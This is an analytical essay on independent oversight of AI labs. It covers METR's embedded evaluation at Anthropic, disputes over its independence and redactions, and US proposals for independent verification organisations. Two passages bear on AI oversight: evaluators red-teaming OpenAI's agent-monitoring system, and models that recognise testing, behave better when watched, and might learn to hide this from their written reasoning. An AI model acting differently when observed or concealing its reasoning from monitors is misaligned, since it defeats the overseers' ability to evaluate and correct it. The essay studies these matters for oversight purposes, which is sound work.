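Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had sped up its research differed only slightly in number, but the difference mattered for their meaning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Privately, it told METR that its central estimate was just below two and that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If that figure were uncertain by only 5 per cent either way, the true value could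 be anywhere from 1.87 to 2.07, and readers would learn almost nothing from "not yet". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

| Date of review | Subject | METR's view | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | sabotage by models | agreed risk was very low | METR accepted the cuts to Anthropic's own report |
| May 2026 | AI doing AI research | conclusion not adequately supported | METR published both versions of its review |
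| October 2026 | misalignment | risk probably low, argument far from adequate | veto and redaction, neither used |
| November 2026 | AI doing AI research | risk low, warning threshold plausibly crossed | redaction, used on most of the best evidence |

As METR's access grew, it could publish a smaller share of its evidence. The October review relied on one document and was published in full. The November assessment drew on far more material, but the published version left out most of the strongest evidence. Deeper access probably improved METR's judgement but made it harder for others to check, so the public has to rely more on METR's independence.

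Two changes would reduce that reliance. Anthropic could release redacted evidence after a fixed delay, since information that would help competitors now may be useless to them in a year. Someone outside the company could also rule on disputed redactions, as an independent panel can rule on complaints against ICANN. A retired judge and technical advisers, all bound to secrecy, could read the redacted and unredacted versions without exposing anything to competitors.

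Evaluators have also begun embedding staff at OpenAI, on a smaller scale. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. METR announced the findings in October. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results.

### Ties that remain without payment

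The sharpest attack on METR's independence came four days after Amodei's announcement, when the newsletter writer SE Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges answers no without qualification, but some of the reasons are much better than others, so they deserve separate treatment.

The best argument against METR's independence is that it relies on the companies for access. Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, and Gyges argues that METR's staff know this. In spring 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledged something close to Gyges's point in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing that its need for good working relations with the companies had shaped its process. Working with four labs helps, since METR would still have three if one shut it out. But an evaluator that embarrassed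 one lab by breaking an agreement would probably be less welcome at the others.

Anthropic would also find it hard to end the arrangement, because it publicly promised permanent access and would have to explain why it had expelled its critics. That would be hardest just after a harsh report, so the greater risk is probably that the company will quietly answer requests more slowly or invite a friendlier evaluator to do the next assessment.

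Gyges also objects that METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free tokens that Gyges estimates are worth millions of dollars. The objection is sound, but METR could easily meet it by using its $71 million in commitments to pay the list price for publicly sold models. That would end the subsidy, but METR would still depend on labs for access to unreleased models, which have no list price.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally count as conflicted. METR publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose conflicts that it cannot remove. Readers can then discount its judgements, but they cannot know by how much. METR could also recuse staff with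 close ties to the lab under review, though in an organisation of 35 people, strict recusal might leave too few who know the subject.

People also move between evaluators, labs and governments. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, once worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who ran the alignment team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the US institute in 2024. Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents. Evaluators who expect to work for or sell to a lab later may be more lenient. The expectation of a later job had far more serious effects on the inspectors who leaked their plans to KPMG. People who left labs over safety concerns, however, may be especially critical of them.

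Donors with stakes in the labs are harder to assess. METR's rule bars donations from the labs' employees but not from their investors. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. METR lists both the fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. Tallinn has spent years paying for work on the dangers of AI, so it would be odd for him to want METR to play them down. But the rule METR asks readers to trust does not cover some of the people with the most to gain.

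Gyges traces a longer chain of funding to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but concedes that this is unproven. RAND and METR had worked together on evaluating AI since 2024, which could also explain the payment. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million in commitments, it is about a seventh of the total, and METR could probably do without it.

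METR's confidentiality rules make its ties to labs harder to judge from outside. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy, and the policy covers funding and relationships with labs as well as unreleased models. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which lab they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. This protects labs against leaks, but it also prevents other colleagues from noticing if a report is becoming too lenient.

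### The case for working closely

Defenders of embedding can point to the GPT-4 test, in which METR kept more distance from the lab and learned much less. An evaluator that stayed outside the lab on principle could not have obtained the 1.97 figure, which came from a private report, or found the weaknesses in the monitoring systems, which emerged from three weeks of work on internal software.

The case for giving evaluators more access is getting stronger as models improve. Some models now recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research (2026), a British evaluator, says that under voluntary access the main way to detect this is to look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have made such remarks. A more capable model may learn to leave them out, and evaluators would then need to look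 inside the model or study its training, which requires more access than an ordinary customer has.

Evaluators also depend on the labs for expertise, because few people know how to get the best performance from a new model, and most of them work at labs or used to. AVERI, an institute for auditing AI, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. Its founding framework, which has 47 co-authors, states that credible audits require deep and secure access to private information, according to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

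Amodei defended embedding by comparing it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have legal authority and the bank cannot send them home. That is right, but supervisors with legal authority can still become too close to the banks they oversee. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had not acted earlier in the run-up to the financial crisis. Beim found that they had been too deferential to the banks and that staff were reluctant to speak up.

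The Health Effects Institute's design suggests a way to keep the benefits of closeness while limiting its drawbacks. METR's six embedded staff could gather evidence and answer questions, while colleagues who had never worked at the lab wrote the verdict. Rotating the six every year or so would also help. Gyges doubts that so small a group can watch a company with thousands of employees, but the group could make surprise checks on a sample, as the engineers in Gujarat did, if it chose which records to examine and the company learned of the choice too late to prepare.

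Closer access does not settle who decides what to do with the findings. METR's reports can influence customers, investors and legislators, but they cannot delay a model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic, which proposed the arrangement, was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

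### Access without control

Access to a company's models makes an evaluator both more capable and more dependent. A November 2026 study of AI evaluations in African countries found this on a larger scale, concluding that access without control reproduces dependence. Suppose a university team in Accra gets free use of a foreign company's model to test how well it handles Twi, a language spoken by millions of Ghanaians. The team can run as many tests as it likes, but the company can replace the model halfway through or ignore the results. It can also end the free use, and the team would then have to ask another foreign company for free access. More free tokens would let the team find more faults without giving it any say over whether the company corrects them.

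METR has far more money and influence than such a team, and policymakers in Washington consider its reports. But like that team, it can see only what a lab lets it see, for as long as the lab allows.

Anthropic could protect METR's access by contract, without any new law. The contract could guarantee access for, say, three years, allow early termination only for a serious breach and send disputes to an arbitrator. Donor governments accept a similar restraint when they sign pledges to Gavi's bond facility. Anthropic could still refuse to renew, so the protection would weaken towards the end of each term unless the parties renewed early.

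Anthropic has gone some way towards accepting outside rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every leading developer engage a qualified independent evaluator, and that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and secure their funding and access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Illinois will require the largest developers to commission outside audits from 2028. A legal duty to admit an evaluator would stop a lab from shutting everyone out, but if the lab still chose which one to admit, METR would be competing with others who might ask for less.

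## Independent verification organisations in US AI law

The usual US approach to deciding who qualifies as an outside evaluator of AI labs is for a public agency to license or designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws on IVOs, Illinois ordered yearly audits of the largest labs, and two members of the House of Representatives proposed a federal licence. Under all of these schemes, the lab chooses who checks it.

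### Where the idea came from

Fathom, an American nonprofit, has led the campaign for IVOs. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so legislators should set the goal and leave the methods to "a competitive market of independent verifiers", as Fathom put it when welcoming a federal bill. In a Fathom poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. Few respondents can have heard of IVOs before the poll described them, so the result mostly shows that people liked the description.

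The fullest early argument for such bodies came from the policy writer Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary system:

1. A law lets the government authorise and oversee private governance bodies, as many as it sees fit.
2. Each body checks whether labs meet a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands.
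3. A lab decides whether to join and which body to join.
4. A lab that joins gains protection from tort claims, meaning private lawsuits for harm, when customers misuse its models.

Ball prefers this to a single regulator mainly because AI changes so fast. By his estimate, a capability that is expensive today costs about a tenth as much a year later, so many more people, including criminals, can afford it. Labs also update their models almost weekly, so he proposes overseeing the whole company instead of approving one model at a time. A private body could also pass safety findings between rival labs, which might break antitrust law if they shared them directly. Nobody yet knows which way of checking works best, so Ball would let several compete.

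Competition is also the weak point. Ball expects the private bodies to compete on cost, among other things. Despite the proposal's safeguards against a race to the bottom, a lab choosing its overseer is in much the same position as a bank choosing its rating agency before 2008, and the legal protection gives the lab a strong reason to seek a certificate from any body that will grant one.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit without a licence

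Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. California and New York already made such companies publish safety plans and report incidents, but Illinois was the first state to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026).

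From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". No agency licenses the auditor, who needs only "demonstrated competence" and access to people with technical expertise in model safety. The Act's two rules on independence bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party" and from making payment depend on the result.

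Kalkar and colleagues summarise this as a requirement that auditors be "financially independent", which overstates it, since the Act expressly lets the lab pay the auditor. An auditor that earned 90 per cent of its income from one lab might still comply if neither owned a share of the other. A court might also have to decide whether a commercial partnership, such as the one between Accenture and Anthropic, counts as a financial interest. The ban on payment by results stops the crudest abuse but leaves in place the incentive that mattered in Gujarat, where auditors wanted the same plants to hire them again.

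The audit also has a narrow scope. A lab must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor reports whether the lab "substantially complied" with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework. A lab whose framework promises little would therefore probably pass if it kept those promises.

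A lab that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than a day's revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

### California and Connecticut: a licence without a compulsory audit

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), including criteria for suspending or removing them. It does not require any company to hire one. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed". The IVO may take payment from that party "at reasonable market rates" if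 the amount does not depend on the findings. Designated IVOs must report changes in their funding every year.

The agency must also convene working groups on its standards and criteria that include both engineers from competing AI companies and safety experts. AI companies will therefore help shape the standards that the organisations checking them must meet. Kalkar and colleagues also list a companion law, AB 1405, which requires anyone who audits AI systems to join a state registry by 2029.

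Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up an experiment, running from October 2027 until March 2031, in which the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs and companies may volunteer to have their models verified. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes a "definition of the acceptable levels of risk", along with the measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Kalkar and colleagues, however, describe the standards as set by the state. The act requires an IVO to be an "independent third-party entity" with policies against conflicts of interest, but the relevant section does not define independence.

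The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. That is probably enough time to learn whether companies volunteer, but not whether verified models do less harm.

Two other states are further behind. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill from December 2025 would offer a voluntary licence.

| | Who must undergo checks | Who approves the checker | Key words on independence |
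|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | large developers, yearly from 2028 | nobody | no "financial interest in the other party" |
| California | nobody | Government Operations Agency | "no operational or management dependence" |
| Connecticut | nobody | Department of Consumer Protection | "independent third-party entity" |

The Illinois and California laws could work together. A lab that needs an audit under Illinois law could hire an IVO designated by California, and the Illinois attorney general could treat the designation as evidence of competence. But California's rules are due on the day the Illinois audits begin, so the first auditors will probably start work without a designation.

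### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have CAISI, the federal AI institute, license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit large developers twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also block some state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought the plan did too little. Some in the industry objected to the auditing regime as "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

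The same two members introduced a more developed version in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has also been a fellow, notes that each developer would retain an IVO "of its choice".

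The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains several safeguards that the state laws lack:

- An IVO needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must find that it has shown "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". That covers more than independence from one client.
- The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the lab simultaneously, at least every six months, so the lab cannot negotiate changes before the government sees it.
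- The lab publishes a redacted version, but the Under Secretary can read the full text and rule on whether a redaction goes too far.
- An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model.
- Congress's audit office reports every year on how independent the IVOs are.

The bill would also change what the checker judges. In Illinois the auditor compares a lab's conduct with its own promises, whereas a federal IVO would decide whether the lab's precautions are adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO might therefore have to judge whether faster drug research is worth a slightly higher chance of an engineered epidemic. Technical knowledge can inform that judgement but cannot settle it, as with the European standards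 on fairness in hiring. Under the bill, a private body picked by the lab would make the judgement.

Neither proposal is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

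The Trump administration and the leading labs have a "voluntary accord" on independent evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues, who surveyed the laws as of October 2026, treated the accord as current and criticised it for endorsing issuer-pays evaluation. A lab could leave the accord without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise.

Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would have the government act only if an evaluation found that an AI system posed "imminent catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase as its trigger for emergency orders. The shared wording alone does not show that Anthropic wrote the rule, and the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion had already appeared in California's AI safety law. But the labs have helped make catastrophe the main subject of American AI oversight, and more common harms, such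 as those from a biased hiring tool, mostly fall below these thresholds.

### Kalkar and colleagues' design

All these laws cover who may do the checking in more detail than how the checkers should be paid. Kalkar and colleagues focus on payment. They begin by arguing that lawmakers should decide which uses of AI need an outside check, because the same model may screen job applicants in one company and draft emails in another, and only the first use may warrant a check. Their design then separates tasks that the existing laws leave to the lab or to one agency.

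An *oversight body* decides which organisations qualify as IVOs, and for what kind of work. An IVO approved to test AI tutors in schools could not automatically test a model's hacking skills. The oversight body inspects a sample of each IVO's work and can withdraw its status, but it does not carry out evaluations itself, because it would then be reviewing its own methods.

A *fund administrator* collects money from the companies, assigns an IVO to each evaluation and pays the IVO. The administrator is part of the oversight body but has separate governance, in which neither companies nor IVOs take part. It never sees the findings, so it cannot reward or punish an IVO for them.

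The money would come from compulsory fees on a sliding scale. Kalkar and colleagues cite the US audit regulator's fee on listed companies and a 1992 law under which drug companies pay for the government's review of their products. They reject a trust like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board because it relies too much on the company's goodwill. A public body would approve the budget and the fees.

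Qualified IVOs compete for assignments. Each submits a plan stating the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects technically weak plans before comparing prices, and rotates the work when several IVOs qualify. A company may object to an IVO for a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it cannot choose the replacement.

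The administrator divides the fund into five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues do not propose amounts, so the last column below shows one possible split of $50 million a year, enough for ten evaluations at $3 million each.

| Account | What it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | the evaluations themselves | $30 million |
| Protected reserve | repeat tests, responses to incidents, disputed findings | $8 million |
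| Shared methods and new entrants | training, proficiency tests, reusable tools | $6 million |
| Public reporting | summaries of findings across evaluations | $1 million |
| Administration and oversight | assigning work, security, appeals, financial audits | $5 million |

The protected reserve is the most original of the five. A disputed finding usually needs a second test, and the party that wants to suppress the finding has good reason not to pay for one. If a company contests a finding, the administrator appoints other qualified IVOs to examine it, and they are paid from the reserve. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto spending from the reserve.

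The fees would hardly burden the labs. Five companies at the FRONTIER Act's top threshold would together spend at least $50 billion on AI over three years, or nearly $17 billion a year, and $50 million is about 0.3 per cent of that annual figure. The fund's reliance on a few payers is a bigger problem. If the five paid 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of the fund, the effective number of payers would be 3.8, whereas the audit regulator collects from thousands of companies. If the largest lab fell below the threshold or moved abroad, the other four would have to pay two thirds more to keep the fund the same size. Kalkar and colleagues propose eventually charging companies that use AI as well as those that build it, which would make the fund less dependent on the labs.

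The four people behind the design have an interest in it. All are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also work for Humane Intelligence and two for Civitaas Insights, both in the evaluation business. The design would create steady demand for evaluators and pay for new ones to enter the market. The four argue that IVOs should examine everyday uses of AI, which would create far more work than a few frontier labs could. Two of them run a testing initiative that the proposal cites as a good example. However, their rules would stop an IVO from selling advice to the companies it evaluates, which could cost firms like theirs money. Their argument about who pays rests on evidence from other industries that does not depend on their interests.

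### The same lab under two systems

Suppose a lab with $2 billion in revenue promises in its safety framework to test every new model for hacking skills before its own staff use it. In the spring of 2028 it skips the test for one model because a rival is about to release a similar model, and an auditor arrives that autumn.

Under Illinois law, a lab may choose an auditor that bids $1 million for six weeks' work over one that bids $3 million for twelve, provided the cheaper firm is competent. The auditor may ask for internal records, such as those showing when staff began using each model. The Act entitles it to everything "reasonably necessary", but the lab may require it to read the records on the premises without taking notes. The Act names no one to settle disputes over records the lab withholds. The auditor can describe in its report what it reviewed, or resign.

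If the auditor finds that a test is missing, its report goes to the lab, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. The lab makes the redactions and must justify them. State officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, so they would probably have to sue to get the rest. The lab may hire a different auditor the following year. If the auditor earns half its income from the lab, its staff will have considered that risk when deciding whether to call the missing test a "material deviation" or something milder.

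Under the pooled-fund design, the lab has already paid its yearly fee when the administrator invites plans from IVOs that the oversight body has approved for this work. The committee picks one. If the lab offers a summary instead of the records themselves, an arbitration authority decides whether the summary is good enough. The IVO may also report that it had too little evidence to judge. This counts as a proper finding, so the lab gains nothing by stalling.

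The lab and the oversight body both get the full report. The lab then runs the missing test, and the IVO checks the result. If the lab insists that its framework did not cover this model, a panel of other IVOs gives an opinion, paid for from the reserve. The administrator pays the IVO for completing the work and does not know what the IVO found.

| Step | Illinois law | Pooled-fund design |
|---|---|---|
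| Who picks the checker? | the lab | the administrator's committee |
| Who pays? | the lab, directly | the administrator, from compulsory fees |
| Who settles a dispute over access? | nobody named | an arbitration authority |
| Who sees the full report? | the lab and the auditor | the lab, the IVO and the oversight body |
| What does the public see? | a summary and the redacted report | a short standard statement, plus trends across evaluations |

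The pooled fund protects the checker better at almost every step, but the public could learn less from it. Illinois requires the lab to publish the actual report, with parts removed. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the public would instead get a structured statement of what the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limits. In this example, an outside reader would probably learn that the lab had a deficiency and corrected it, but perhaps not that it had skipped a test to keep up with a rival. The FRONTIER Act's publication rule is better than either, since outsiders get the redacted report and an official who has read the full version can overrule the redactions. A legislature could combine that rule with a pooled fund.

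### Too few evaluators

An administrator can assign evaluators only if there are enough of them. If five labs each need an assessment every six months, and a qualified organisation can do two a year properly, five organisations could complete the ten assessments only if none ever had a conflict of interest. Many would have one, because the existing pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with lab staff. Bogen and others at the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, also warn of an intellectual "monoculture" in which evaluators and labs share the same ideas about what could go wrong. A pooled fund removes the financial tie between evaluators and labs but does not reduce this overlap in people and ideas.

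The FRONTIER Act would give the largest labs a year to retain an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This delay is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that an Under Secretary who disliked the scheme could prevent it from starting by never issuing a licence. The yearly compliance audits would still go ahead.

Kalkar and colleagues propose training more people and testing them, partly by slipping simulated cases into their normal work, as some forensic laboratories do. But training takes years, and AI labs can usually pay more than nonprofits. In the short run, legislators could widen the pool of auditors by dividing the work. An experienced auditor with some technical help can check whether a lab ran the tests it promised, so the scarce specialists would be needed only to judge whether those tests were any good.

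### Immature methods

Most of what an IVO would have to measure has no accepted standard yet. Leading labs also release a model about every two months, so a half-yearly report would cover about three releases and a yearly one about six. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the IVO tested. They would also phase in requirements as researchers validate the methods.

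Ball and Fathom offer competition as the remedy, with several IVOs trying different methods and the better ones prevailing. This works if somebody can see which methods are better. Suppose a strict IVO and a lax one each verify three labs for five years, and that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent at each lab under the strict one and 3 per cent at each lab under the lax one. The chance that neither IVO has a catastrophe on its record is

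0.99¹⁵ × 0.97¹⁵ = 0.54

If one independent verification organisation (IVO) were careful and another lax, their records on catastrophes would more likely than not look identical after five years, and the lax one would presumably be cheaper. Competition would be more informative for frequent harms, such as leaks of customers' data, where good and bad checkers soon get different results. For catastrophes, the oversight body has to judge an IVO by the quality of its work, for instance by having someone else repeat a sample of its tests.

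### Political control of the licence

An authority that licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) can influence their findings. Connecticut's commissioner of consumer protection has discretion to remove an IVO if its participation "would not be in the public interest". A commissioner could use that power against a careless IVO or against one whose findings embarrassed a big employer. At the federal level, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill does little to establish the office its licensing scheme depends on.

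Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the oversight body need not be part of the government. Their precedent is ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees through expert reviewers, published criteria and a formal appeals procedure. But ABET does not collect compulsory fees, and a body that did would need a public overseer to approve them. The audit regulator's record shows how much control such an overseer can gain. Fixed terms and published reasons for every refusal or removal would limit this risk while keeping the licensing body accountable.

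Congress could also override the states. Besides the three-year block in the June draft, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from passing new laws on the transparency, auditing and incident reporting of frontier developers. Illinois's Act partly prepares for a federal law by letting a lab comply through equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

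### Legal shields

Ball's proposal gives labs a reason to volunteer for certification, because it protects them from some lawsuits. If a lab faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 billion judgment over misuse, that protection is worth about $100 million a year to it. The lab would gain from buying a $5 million certificate even if the check behind it were worthless, so it has an incentive to choose the least demanding checker. The people harmed would lose their claims whether or not certification had made the model safer.

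In Ball's defence, the shield covers only harm from customers' misuse, and the standard of care is supposed to be higher than a court would otherwise apply. If certified labs were safer, fewer people would need to sue. But whether they would be safer depends on the quality of the verification organisations, which is the least certain part of the plan.

Legislators have mostly backed away from giving verified developers a defence in lawsuits. The first version of California's bill, in 2025, offered certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury and damage. The enacted law treats an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Connecticut lets a company show a court its verification when a private person sues over injury or property damage, but not when the state brings an enforcement action. A company cannot use its verification in this way if it misled its IVO or ignored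 a correction.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs, rather than labs, from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless there was clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO with a budget of $10 million could not survive a $1 billion claim, and few nonprofits would take that risk without some protection. But the rule would also protect a very careless IVO, leaving the loss of its licence as the main penalty. That threat is real because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the precautions at a lab the IVO verified prove inadequate, unless the IVO had warned the lab and recommended a sufficient remedy.

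A better balance would be to make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to a fixed amount, say $20 million, and require them to insure against it. Insurers would then have their own reasons to look closely at an IVO's methods, and would not depend on the lab or the government that issued the licence.
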